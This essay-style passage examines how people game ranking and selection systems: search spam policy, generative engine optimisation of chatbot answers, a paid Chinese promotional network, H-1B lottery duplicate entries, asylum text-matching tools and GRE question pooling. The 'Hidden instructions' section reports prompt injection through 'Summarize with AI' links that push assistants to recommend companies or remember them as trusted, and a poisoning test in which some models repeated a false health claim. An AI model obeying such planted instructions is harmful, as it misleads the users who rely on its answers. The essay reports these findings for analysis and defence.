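Google had proposed changes to its spam policy by May 2026 (The Star, *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine*, 2026), and it announced the outcome in August in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since 30 August, a manual action, the penalty under this policy, has affected results only for people searching from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Within the area, Google may instead treat the hosted section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits and casino pages compete with other casino pages.

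The Commission welcomed the change and said it would monitor how Google applied it, as Reuters reported in *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Companies that breach the Digital Markets Act can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The think tank ITIF, in *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), regards the weaker policy as a harm caused by the act. Google also says that an overbroad reading of the act could stop it from dealing with real threats to its search results.

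In principle, separation fits the problem better than a penalty because it removes the ranking advantage a section gets from the main site without punishing the publisher. But Google says that separation isn't automatic and that a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals, so a company that needs to rank well for only a few weeks may still do so. The same page can now rank differently in Paris and New York, which would allow someone to compare the two remedies.

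### From a list of links to a written answer

Chatbots and AI search tools have changed what an optimiser tries to influence. Martinez (2026) surveys 45 studies in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* and divides how these systems produce an answer into stages. The system first decides whether to search the web. If it does, it retrieves pages, ranks them and gives the text of the top ones to a language model, which writes an answer and cites some of them.

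People who get a list of links can compare the sources before choosing one, but a chatbot's user gets one answer, whose wording may come from a page few people have visited. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the attempt to get a client into such answers. Wen and colleagues divide it into two parts: getting a page retrieved, and shaping what the model then writes.

The paper that named GEO, published by Aggarwal and colleagues in 2023, is the source of the sales claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". According to Martinez, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, the top five Google results for each query and rewrote one of the five in various ways. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, with earlier text counting for more, from 19.3% to 27.2%. Gains came at the expense of other sources. When the researchers added citations, the fifth-placed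 source gained 115% and the first lost 30%.

All five pages were already in front of the model, however. In practice

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If a system retrieves a page for 2% of relevant questions and cites it in 12% of those cases, the page appears in 0.24% of answers. Even if rewriting the page made citation 40% more likely after retrieval, that figure would rise only to about 0.34%. Among the techniques reviewed, Martinez found none with a lasting effect across platforms on whether systems retrieve a page.

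The quality of these answers is hard to compare with that of ordinary search. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, its AI Overviews (summaries above the ordinary results) and the chatbot Gemini. On average, the source lists from any two had less than a fifth of their entries in common. Ordinary search drew more on popular, government and educational sites, while the AI tools drew more on content that Google owns. The comparison covers where the information came from, not whether it was right. Martinez describes a 2023 test of four AI search tools, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence beside them. AI search tools change quickly, so these figures may no longer hold.

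### What gets a page cited

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) ran a much larger test of the advice that agencies sell. Their monitoring platform sent the same commercial questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days in 2026 and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. The questions included 651 about home internet in the United States, a market with a few big brands, and 55 about specialised business software from small vendors.

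Agencies commonly recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions, a summary box, an author's name or labels that software can read. Across all websites, pages with these features got more citations. But well-known sites use these features more, and systems cite well-known sites more anyway, so Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website to remove the effect of the site's reputation.

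| Feature (home internet questions) | Citations, comparing across websites | Citations, comparing within a website |
|---|---|---|
| Questions-and-answers block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable labels | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

No figure in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The page features that passed all the tests were a title and a paragraph that closely matched questions people asked. A match one standard deviation closer on either feature was associated with about 14 to 16% more citations.

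Even so, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the differences in ChatGPT citations between pages of the same site. To see what explained the rest, Chen and Koudas sent the home internet questions to ChatGPT's model 13 more times and recorded its searches. For each question, it typically wrote about four queries, retrieved 26 pages and cited three. All 22,315 pages it cited came from those searches. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Whether the search retrieved a page and how high it ranked explained 32% of the differences in citations between pages.

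Checking Google rankings therefore helps an agency less than it used to. About 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, though about half came from websites that did appear there. ChatGPT also rewrote its searches each time, and two runs on the same day shared about 3% of their queries and 15% of the pages cited. To an agency, this variation looks rather like a randomised rule, though nobody designed it as a defence. Agencies can respond as the firms described by Wen and colleagues do, by generating many versions of a message to cover many possible queries, spreading them over several platforms and repeatedly questioning the live systems to see which versions worked.

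In a controlled experiment, Chen and Koudas also showed the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model showed no such preference. In another experiment, the models ranked products from short factual profiles after being told that the brand names were assigned at random. One profile reached ChatGPT's top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) reports a similar bias, with a page ranking 0.44 places higher, on a five-place scale, under its real brand and product names than under invented ones.

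These experiments used the small, cheap models available through the companies' programming interfaces, and the citation figures are associations. Still, the results help explain who buys GEO. Models often mention well-known brands from memory, without a supporting page, but a small software vendor depends on what the search finds. When ChatGPT cited an outside page that named a small vendor, the odds that its answer named the vendor were about 40 times higher. For big internet brands, the odds were four times higher.

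### Companies that rank themselves first

The easiest supporting page for a company to produce is one on its own site. In June 2026 The Atlantic reported that the shop software company Shopify had published at least 60 ranked lists naming itself the best e-commerce platform, and that ChatGPT had cited them when it recommended shop software. Truelogic, a marketing agency that summarised the report, says the practice has spread among business software companies. People who read such a list can see whose blog it is on, but a chatbot may cite the ranking without mentioning the conflict of interest.

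An agency can do the same thing less visibly. PPC Land (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation of First Page Sage, an American firm that places statements praising a client on at least ten websites, most of which belong to other clients. In the earlier cases, having many clients gave intermediaries information. Here it also gives the firm websites to publish on, and a chatbot can treat statements on ten sites as ten independent opinions. Evan Bailyn, the firm's chief executive, admitted that it had failed one client, a company that wanted ChatGPT to stop describing it as based in China. Major news outlets had already reported that it was.

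Measurements from within the trade suggest that companies get uneven results from publishing lists that rank their own products. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* covers 232,000 citations of ranked lists, mostly about software, between December 2025 and February 2026. About 11% of the citations were to lists in which a company ranked its own product, but only about 4% of ChatGPT's were. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the SEO consultant Lily Ray found that Google's AI answers may cite such a list and then recommend the competitors on it, leaving out the company that wrote it.

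Outright falsehoods can also end up in AI answers. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post about winning an imaginary hot-dog-eating contest. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews then named Germain as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. This was easy to achieve because hardly anyone else had written on the subject.

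The security firm Lasso tested a more dangerous false claim, that colloidal silver heals coeliac disease. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports the results of 5,525 runs on five models. When the claim was presented in a list format with fake editorial endorsements, Llama-4-Maverick repeated it as true in 98% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 84%. Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted it. Results varied greatly by model, and the weaker models treated repetition of the claim as confirmation.

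### A paid network, traced to the answers

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, traced one Chinese operation from its accounts to the answers that cited them. They paid a GEO firm to promote a company that didn't exist, and so obtained two articles they knew were advertising. They then looked up the other brands those accounts promoted, found more accounts promoting those brands, and repeated the process on three publishing platforms. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account for the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. A person who checked a sample without seeing these signals agreed with the rule on 92% of the accounts it had picked.

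The researchers found 3,755 accounts and analysed 1,985 of them, which had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. Most of the articles advertised ordinary goods and services, though health products made up 17% of those for lesser-known clients and financial services 14%. The accounts often had names like those of news outlets. On Bilibili, the platform with the fullest records, the median account had nine followers, so it is very unlikely that the articles were meant for human subscribers.

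Tang and colleagues next asked nine assistants the kinds of buyers' questions that the articles targeted. Of the 1,580 pages the assistants cited, 4.5% came from network accounts. Including copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and including every page that named the client, even genuine coverage, raises it to 20%. Baidu's assistant Wenxin relied on the network most, at 18% on the strictest count, mainly through a publishing platform that Baidu owns. In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's client in 52% of answers and a leading competitor in 68%.

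None of this proves that the articles caused the recommendations. Some clients also have independent coverage. Whether an answer named a client depended on the product category and was not clearly related to the number of articles, either among the 14 clients in this set or in a separate test of 40. When the researchers asked about a stock-tipping firm with a regulatory penalty, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the penalty, even though the network had published articles defending the firm. Clients may be paying for a much less reliable service than the one they were offered.

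The network also changed its articles after public exposure. In March 2026 China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting assistants to recommend a fictitious product, and presented ranked lists as evidence. On Bilibili, titles with a ranking fell from 50% of the network's articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Articles for one bicycle brand kept using rankings until September, then switched within days to a format that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing. Given the timing, these changes may have been a response to the broadcast, but clients may simply have wanted something different.

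### Hidden instructions

Some companies have given AI assistants direct instructions instead of trying to persuade them. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which Microsoft described hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links, designed to make assistants recommend particular companies. A reader who clicks such a link to get a summary also sends the hidden instructions to the assistant. Phan Nay reports that some of these instructions tell the assistant to remember a company as a trusted source, which could also affect its later answers.

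Edward Sturm, an SEO consultant, told Phan Nay that he finds this more worrying than paid publicity because people can do it anonymously. He recommends clearing an assistant's memory regularly. A flattering article gives the gatekeeper misleading evidence, while a hidden instruction is meant to change how the gatekeeper judges evidence. Language models that judge CVs face a related problem, covered in a later section.

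### What the companies have done in reply

Google told Phan Nay that it had already acted against low-quality lists promoting particular brands, and it told the Wall Street Journal that its AI search features rely on ranking systems long hardened against spam. OpenAI said it takes steps to detect and disrupt low-credibility sources, but neither company gave figures with its statements.

Outside measurements are mixed. Peec AI saw no fall in citations of self-promoting lists over the twelve weeks it measured. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports that ChatGPT's citations of ranked lists dropped by 30%, from about 160,000 to 111,000, while Google's AI Overviews cited them at least as often as before on the same questions. ChatGPT may have begun to treat the format as less reliable, or its search may have changed for other reasons. Chen and Koudas found that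 only 14% of the differences in ChatGPT's citations between pages of a site still matched the earlier pattern after ten weeks, so agencies' data go out of date quickly whatever the cause.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes that, before writing an answer, the model sort retrieved pages into those it may use as evidence, those it may use only as a fallback, and those it must ignore, using guidance drawn from past cases. This could catch a clumsy advert. It would have more trouble with a well-written article that differs from honest ones mainly in who paid for it. The bicycle campaign also shows how quickly a network can replace a suspicious format.

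Tang and colleagues recommend looking at the accounts instead. This is intermediary-level enforcement, which acts against the firm or its accounts as well as the single page. The formats changed after the broadcast, but the network still had shared templates, same-week campaigns and copies that often appeared on another platform within the hour. One title about anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Template detection, which searches for texts so alike that they probably share an author, would find that quickly. Tang and colleagues also suggest that assistants treat pages from one cluster as a single source, so that ten matching opinions would count as one even if nobody identified the agency. Neither measure has had a live test, and a network that knew about them could vary its titles and post more slowly, though this would take more effort.

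### The optimisers' case

Many optimisers would object to being grouped with people who publish false claims, such as the fake hot-dog champions. Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2020), in *Outside the industry, nobody knows what we do*, interviewed 15 German optimisers, content managers and online journalists, who regarded SEO as necessary for making good content visible and thought that most users didn't know it existed. Aleyda Solis, who runs an SEO agency and appeared in the Wall Street Journal article, complained that the article ignored the difference between helping a brand appear where it deserves to and helping one appear where it doesn't.

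The evidence supports part of this. Google's systems can have trouble reading pages that load their text through scripts or images, so somebody has to make those pages readable. In Chen and Koudas's data, the advice that held up was to write a title and a paragraph that answer what people ask, which also helps readers. Dan Houy closed Lorelight, a tool for tracking brands in AI answers, in October 2025 after concluding that the brands that did well had good content, mentions in respected publications and expertise, and used no special technique for AI.

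Martinez proposes separating optimisation from manipulation by asking whether the text is true, whether a rewrite keeps its meaning, whether the publisher discloses the interest behind it and whether it contains hidden instructions. By that test, a clear page about a good hot tub is honest, but repeating the praise on ten other clients' blogs is dishonest, at least without a label. Labelling is the difficult part commercially, because small vendors that respected publications don't mention have the most to gain from pages that look independent. Houy's advice suits brands that already have such coverage.

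## Immigration: the H-1B visa lottery and template applications

A search agency has to work out what Google or ChatGPT rewards, but everyone knew that a computer picked entries at random in the American lottery for skilled-worker visas. Some staffing firms gained an advantage by entering the same person many times.

The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign worker temporarily for a job that needs at least a bachelor's degree in a particular subject. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with an American master's degree or higher. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap. When employers ask for more, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), holds a lottery.

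Before 2020, employers had to prepare a full petition with supporting documents for each worker, without knowing whether USCIS would open it. Since March 2020 they have registered online with basic details of the company and the worker, and they prepare a petition only if USCIS picks the registration. This saved honest employers a lot of wasted work, but it also meant that an extra lottery entry required only a 10-dollar fee and a few minutes of typing.

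### What a dozen tickets were worth

Any number of employers could register the same worker, and each registration counted as a separate ticket. If each ticket has a chance p of winning, a worker with n tickets wins at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

In the first draw of 2023, p was 14.6%, so a worker registered by twelve companies had about an 85% chance of selection (1 − 0.854¹²). The formula treats the draws as independent, which isn't strictly true because USCIS picks a set number of tickets, but with three-quarters of a million tickets the error is negligible.

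Results from the 2020 lottery fit the formula well. DHS (2023) published those results when it proposed to redesign the lottery, and the table compares them with the formula's predictions.

| Tickets for one person | People, 2020 | Won in the first draw, 2020 | Formula, 2020 | Formula, first draw of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239,888 | 45.2% | 45.2% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 10,238 | 66.9% | 69.9% | 27.1% |
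| 3 | 1,946 | 83.9% | 83.5% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 559 | 88.0% | 91.0% | 46.8% |

Extra tickets helped more as the odds got worse. In 2020, four tickets gave a worker roughly twice the chance that one did, and in 2023 more than three times the chance. Every firm that entered duplicates lowered the odds for everyone else, which gave other firms a stronger reason to do the same.

### The record year

Official documents name each lottery after the fiscal year in which the visas start, so the March 2023 lottery is the fiscal 2024 lottery. The table uses the year of the draw. The ticket counts up to 2025 come from WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics*.

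| Lottery | What was new | Eligible tickets | Tickets for people with more than one | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Online registration | 269,424 | 28,125 | 253,000 |
| 2021 | | 301,447 | 90,143 | 236,000 |
| 2022 | Employers certify that they aren't colluding | 474,421 | 165,180 | 357,000 |
| 2023 | | 758,994 | 408,891 | 446,000 |
| 2024 | One entry per person | 470,342 | 47,314 | 442,000 |
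| 2025 | Registration fee rises from $10 to $215 | 343,981 | 7,828 | 339,000 |
| 2026 | $100,000 fee for workers from abroad; more entries for higher pay | about 211,600 | | |

(The counts of people for the first three years include some whose registrations USCIS later ruled out.)

DHS also found that the largest number of tickets for one person rose from 18 in 2020 to 41 in 2021 and 83 in 2022. In April 2023, USCIS warned that some companies seemed to be trying to gain an unfair advantage, according to Bloomberg Government's *H-1B Registration Numbers Suggest Attempts to Cheat Lottery* (2023). Wall Street Journal figures in *H-1B Lottery FY 2024 Data and Fraud Investigations* show that about 96,000 people had more than one ticket. Investigators had traced these tickets to a handful of small companies, which The PIE News describes as technology firms.

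Bloomberg News sued for the underlying records and obtained 1.8 million of them. *Investigating how loopholes and middlemen are breaking America's H-1B visa system*, an account by one of its reporters in Grotto, describes an operator who used a dozen companies to enter the same workers up to 15 times each and won hundreds of visas over four years. The companies then hired the workers out to other businesses and kept part of their pay. The operator, who is also a politician in India, denies involvement. Bloomberg estimates that companies won about 15,500 visas in the 2023 lottery, or one in six, by entering workers more than once.

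None of this needed the knowledge that Italian accountants or loan officers built up across many cases. The operator's advantage was owning a dozen companies, since an ordinary applicant can't quickly find twelve employers. The credit firms of 2007 had a similar advantage in their access to other people's card accounts.

### Lawful duplicates and unlawful ones

A worker with two independent job offers could lawfully have two lottery entries, and DHS accepted that very good candidates might have several. Before the 2022 lottery, it began requiring employers to certify on the form that the job offer was legitimate and that they had not worked with anyone else to unfairly improve the worker's chances. From then on, two companies that agreed to enter the same person broke the rules, even if both jobs existed.

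The certification didn't stop the growth. The number of registrations for people who had more than one rose by 83% that year and by 148% the year after. Some employers probably lied, and others may have thought their arrangements were within the rules. The law firm Constangy suggested in *USCIS investigating alarming level of potential H-1B fraud* that some of the companies under investigation might have exploited a badly drafted regulation without committing a crime.

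People with one ticket were worse off, though by less than the 14.6% suggests. Someone with twelve tickets could win several times but use only one visa, so USCIS had to draw again later in 2023 to fill the quota. It picked 188,400 tickets in all, so one ticket had about a 25% chance over the year, and twelve tickets gave about a 97% chance. In 2024, with almost the same number of people and no advantage from duplicates, each person had about a 29% chance. The wait also hurt some people already in the United States, who couldn't stay long enough for a later draw.

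### One person, one entry

Advisers could improve a case's odds in the H-1B lottery by entering it more than once, as they could in any random draw that allows repeat entries. USCIS removed this weakness by counting each person only once in the draw.

The DHS (2024) rule, issued in time for that year's lottery, counts each worker once, no matter how many employers register them. If the worker wins, every employer that registered them may file a petition, so the worker can choose between the employers. Employers must now give the number of the worker's passport or other travel document, because otherwise a firm could enter the same person under two spellings of a name. Someone with two passports may use only one. DHS first proposed accepting only passports, but allowed other travel documents after people pointed out that refugees and stateless people often can't get a passport.

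DHS was already running some investigations, but it explained that pursuing each offender took too long and that it would do better to remove the advantage from cheating. USCIS could do this by redesigning the lottery because the extra entries had no purpose except to change the odds. The IRS can't prevent false credit claims this way, since a claim pays only if someone believes the facts in it.

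Bloomberg Government's *Duplicate H-1B Registrations Plummet in Wake of Lottery Overhaul* (2024) reports that registrations for people who had more than one fell by over 88% in the first year after the overhaul, while all eligible registrations fell by about 38%. The number of people registered fell only from about 446,000 to about 442,000, so nearly all of the 289,000 registrations that disappeared were duplicates.

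Employers with independent, genuine offers for the same worker still had to register separately, since only a registered employer can file a petition. The 47,314 duplicate registrations that remained therefore roughly indicate how common such offers were, and they suggest that most of the 408,891 duplicates in 2023 were submitted only to improve the odds of selection.

Fear of investigation may explain part of the fall, because USCIS had announced its inquiries between the two lotteries. The figures don't show how much of the fall came from that fear and how much from the redesign. But employers had risked referral to law enforcement for false statements since online registration began, and duplicates had multiplied anyway. The redesign also deters people who don't expect to be caught.

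The drop in duplicates accounts for less than a third of the 126,000 fall in registrations in 2025. Faegre Drinker (2025) reports that duplicates fell from 47,314 to 7,828 that year. The law firm BAL puts the number of people entered at about 339,000, roughly 103,000 fewer than the year before. The registration fee had just risen more than 20-fold, which would have discouraged employers from entering workers they were unsure about hiring. Employers may also have been hiring less.

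The redesigned lottery counts people instead of registrations, but a company can still register far more people than it needs, because each of them has only one entry, as the new rule requires. This works for a large outsourcing company with many similar employees abroad, since it doesn't mind which of them win. Grotto describes how the outsourcer Cognizant sharply increased its requests as the odds worsened, and so received about the same number of visas each year. Cognizant says it fully complies with the law.

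### More tickets for higher pay

In 2026 USCIS went back to giving some workers more lottery entries than others, this time according to pay. The Labor Department sorts the usual wages for each occupation in each area into four levels. Under DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), a worker gets one entry if the offered pay is at the lowest level and four if it reaches the highest. If each entry had a 20% chance, a worker would have a 20% chance of being selected at level one and about a 59% chance at level four.

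A company that wants better odds can offer more money, which is what DHS hopes for. It can also leave the pay alone and change what the pay is compared with. People who commented on the proposal foresaw several ways to do this:

- An employer could put the job under an occupation with lower typical wages. One commenter's example was a manager whom the employer lists as an industrial engineer.
- It could place the job in a cheap town, where an ordinary city salary counts as a high one, and move the worker back later. A remote job makes this easier still.
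- It could offer a high hourly rate for a part-time job.

An immigration lawyer or staffing firm that files hundreds of petitions would soon learn which occupation codes USCIS questions and which it accepts, so knowledge gained across cases is more useful here than it was in the old lottery.

DHS replied that the petition must match the registration, including the occupation code, and that it can deny a later petition that lowers the pay or moves the job if it decides the employer was trying to improve the odds. If a job has several locations, USCIS uses the one that gives the lowest pay level. It also uses the lowest pay level in any registration for the same person, so duplicates can now only lower the worker's odds. This removes the reason to register a worker through friendly shell companies, but it also affects a worker with two genuine offers, one at level four and one at level one.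 That worker gets a single entry and would do better to turn down the level-one offer before the employer registers it.

DHS does allow an employer to permanently move a job to a cheaper area. This falls somewhere between improvement and manipulation, because the worker really is well paid by local standards but is no more skilled than before.

Ranking applicants by salary alone would have removed the advantage of choosing a particular job code or location. Some commenters favoured this, citing research that it would raise the median H-1B salary by 52%, compared with 3% for the weighted lottery. DHS refused because the visas would then go mainly to computing and engineering jobs in expensive cities. That objection is reasonable, but without a salary ranking USCIS has to judge case by case whether a job description is honest.

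The pay rule's effect is hard to separate so far from that of the $100,000 fee, which arrived at almost the same time. The White House imposed the fee in September 2025 on employers bringing in new H-1B workers from abroad, who made up about four in ten new H-1B workers in recent years. SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap* reports about 211,600 registrations in 2026, down 38.5%. Only 17.7% of the winners were at the lowest wage level. Bloomberg Law's *Workers' H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026) found that several law firms' clients won well over half the time, compared with about a third in earlier years. The lawyers mostly credited the fee for shrinking the pool. Better odds also reduce the reward for gaming the pay levels, but that reward will rise again if the pool grows.

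*Judge strikes down $100K H1-B visa fee* (Weaver, 2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026. In October, IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026) quoted congressional researchers who described it as temporarily blocked. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap, including those for people already in the country. A fee of that size would make both manipulation and honest hiring expensive.

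### Invented jobs and staged robberies

USCIS can recognise a duplicate lottery entry by its passport number. Most other immigration cases depend on documents and personal histories, and a consultant can reuse one client's whole case for others.

A well-known American example involves asylum, which protects people who have been persecuted in their own country or have good reason to fear it. In 2012 federal prosecutors in New York charged 26 people, including six lawyers, over false asylum claims for Chinese clients. Many of the claims used a few stock themes, such as forced abortion and religious persecution. These themes helped the fraudsters because officers knew that real applicants had suffered the same things.

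Other consultants have manufactured the evidence. The Justice Department's *Indian National Sentenced for Visa Fraud Conspiracy* describes how Rambhai Patel staged armed robberies so that the supposed victims could apply for immigration benefits. The clients paid thousands of dollars each. A judge sentenced Patel to just over 20 months in prison and ordered the forfeiture of $850,000. A Texas indictment announced by the Justice Department alleges that two people advertised nonexistent jobs, took money from visa seekers and paid some of it back as wages to make the jobs look real.

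Some H-1B petitions were for invented jobs even before anyone could enter the lottery cheaply. Prosecutors charged the owner of a San Jose staffing firm in one such case in 2019, and the Justice Department's *Owner Of San Jose-Based Technology Staffing Firm Pleads Guilty To Visa Fraud* records the guilty plea. The lottery's redesign doesn't address these petitions, which officers find by checking the employer, sometimes with an unannounced visit.

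Talent visas give consultants more room to work within the law. The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, isn't subject to the H-1B cap or its pay levels, and one commenter on the 2025 rule expected employers to turn to it. Applicants support their cases with evidence such as prizes, press coverage and invitations to judge other people's work. An adviser can help a strong scientist find and document overlooked achievements, but can also tell a weak candidate which awards accept nearly everyone who pays to enter. The two files may look much the same on paper, so an officer has to know how selective each prize is to tell them apart.

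### Searching asylum stories for shared text

In August 2022, USCIS announced a tool for finding reused stories called Asylum Text Analytics, which searched the written accounts in asylum applications for language that appeared in more than one. Talking Politics (2023) illustrates its criticism of the tool with a mock-up of plagiarism software, which is a fair comparison. This kind of template detection suits the problem in one respect, because a computer can compare every file with every other, while a single officer who interviews a few applicants a day might never see two copies of the same story.

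Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings From an Analysis* reports that DHS had shut the tool down by the end of 2024, but the method still seems to be in use. *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Alma, a company that sells immigration services, describes a "sentence similarity" model in the DHS list of AI systems. The model compares accounts across humanitarian applications and flags similar wording, and an officer decides what to do about it. Alma found no sign that USCIS uses the model on employment visas.

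There seem to be no public figures on how often either tool was right. Refugees International went to court for records on the use of AI in asylum cases, according to Law360's *USCIS Pressed To Unveil How It Uses AI In Asylum Cases*. Without accuracy figures, nobody outside the agency can say how likely a flag is to be correct, which depends heavily on how common copying is.

If 2,000 of 100,000 applications contain a copied false story, a tool that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 1,600 false applications and 4,900 honest ones. About three in four flagged applicants would be telling the truth. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises in any search for something rare. The rate of wrongful flags matters most here, and there are good reasons to think it could be high.

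### Why true stories look alike

An asylum applicant often tells their story in one language, an interpreter puts it into English, and a lawyer or volunteer writes it down. If the interpreter always translates a certain phrase as "they beat me with sticks until I lost consciousness", every client who uses that phrase to describe a beating by soldiers will have the same sentence in their statement. A lawyer will also arrange each account around the legal questions of who harmed the applicant, why, and why the police at home couldn't help. Neighbours who fled the same attack will also describe the same events.

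Shared text is therefore decent evidence that two applications had the same author, but much weaker evidence that either is false. Tang and colleagues could count matching articles as one opinion because each was presented as independent. Asylum applicants don't claim to have worded their statements independently, and many of them couldn't have written them in English.

Talking Politics goes further, arguing that the programme has little basis in linguistics or anthropology and builds in the assumption that most applicants lie. Rep. Grijalva's office (2024) asked USCIS how it would prevent discriminatory results, for instance if officers had treated applicants from some countries unfairly in the past and its tools then flagged people from those countries. Mijente's *Automating Deportation* (2024) lists Asylum Text Analytics among the tools that help automate decisions on immigration benefits.

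DHS usually answers that a person reviews the output, and for that reason it has classified several tools as having no effect on people's rights. Just Security disputes this, because a flag can feed into an investigation and because people tend to defer to a computer's output. The loan officers at the European bank didn't defer to their model at all, but they earned a bonus for challenging its results, an incentive that an asylum officer with a long queue and a file marked as suspicious doesn't have.

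Template detection could still be useful if officers paid attention to which words match. Two clients of one lawyer may share a paragraph on the political situation without anyone having done anything wrong. It is much stranger if they share small details unrelated to the law, such as the colour of the van and the name of the dog. A tool that ignored stock phrases and looked for matching details like these would flag fewer honest people, although nobody has published a test of this on asylum files.

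USCIS could also start with the preparer. The asylum form has a signature line for anyone who prepares it for someone else, which lets the agency group files by preparer, much as the IRS does. If one preparer's files share odd details, investigators can question the preparer before they doubt any particular client. Some of those clients may also be victims, with genuine claims that the preparer replaced with a stock story because it had worked before. This approach is weak against consultants who sell stories, because they are unlikely to sign the forms, just as ghost preparers don't sign tax returns. Text matching would help most in those cases, because it can connect files that don't share a preparer's name.

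Consultants can respond by varying the wording, which a language model can now do in seconds. A dishonest adviser could give every client the same invented story in different words. An honest volunteer who uses the same software to tidy up ten true accounts might make them sound more alike. Credit bureaus face a similar problem with template complaints. For asylum, the interview is probably a better safeguard than any comparison of texts, because applicants have to answer questions the consultant didn't foresee.

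## Admissions consultants, test coaches and automated scoring

Admission tests, like asylum interviews, are hard to rehearse when the questions are new each time. Once people could take a test by computer on almost any day, test companies began to reuse questions, and candidates could tell others what to expect.

### Rebuilding a test from memory

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a nonprofit, runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance test for American graduate schools. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that about 420,000 students would take it that year, a quarter of them on computer. The paper version ran four times a year with different questions each time. The computer version ran almost every day, and ETS reused some questions from one day to the next.

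Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994) reports that Kaplan, a test-coaching company, sent about 20 people to take the computer test over several weeks to show that it was vulnerable to cheating. They pooled what they remembered and recreated portions of the test. ETS suspended computer testing until 3 January, though it had no evidence that any candidate had cheated this way.

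The arithmetic favours the coach. If a pool holds N questions and each client remembers k of them at random, the share that n clients recover between them is, on average,

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^n$$

| Clients who each recall 10 questions | Share of a 600-question pool | Share of a 1,200-question pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28.5% | 15.4% |
| 50 | 56.8% | 34.2% |
| 100 | 81.4% | 56.7% |
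| 200 | 96.5% | 81.2% |

After 200 clients, someone who faced 60 questions from the smaller pool would already have seen about 58 of them. The computer GRE was harder to cover because it was adaptive, picking questions to suit each candidate. But candidates of similar ability would tend to get similar questions, so a coach whose clients were similar might need fewer clients.

A large part of ETS's answer was to enlarge the question pool, although doubling the pool only doubles the number of clients a coach needs to memorise it. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reports that ETS denied anyone could have cheated by memorising questions, but promised more pools, hundreds of additional questions and more scrambling.

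Within a few years, candidates were pooling questions themselves, without a coaching firm. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) describes how people in China, South Korea and Taiwan took the computer test, which ran six days a week, then posted the questions they remembered on Chinese and Korean websites. ETS looked at score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, according to CBS News. Government Technology reports that the sharp increase was only in the verbal part of the test.

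ETS's press release *Paper-Based GRE General Test Returning to Parts of Asia* (6 August 2002) announced that computer testing would stop in those places on 1 October. Candidates could take a paper version on 23 November 2002 or 15 March 2003. The paper test repeated no questions, so a list of old ones was of little use.

The remedy worked by removing the convenience that had caused the problem, and it affected every test taker in the region, more than 55,000 students a year according to Government Technology. Chinese students complained in the South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes* that the change branded them as cheats, and one graduate said that most people studied on their own. The full test did not return to computers there until the revised GRE of August 2011, as Yun (2011) reported in *ETS offers taker-friendly revised GRE test*.

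The same trade-off has come back with tests taken at home. The Law School Admission Council introduced remote testing for its entrance exam, the LSAT, during the pandemic. In August 2025 it announced it would suspend online testing in mainland China after reports of widespread cheating, according to the National Jurist's *LSAC to end remote LSAT starting August 2026 over security concerns*. The ABA Journal notes that the council offers no in-person test there, so honest candidates now have to travel abroad to take the exam.

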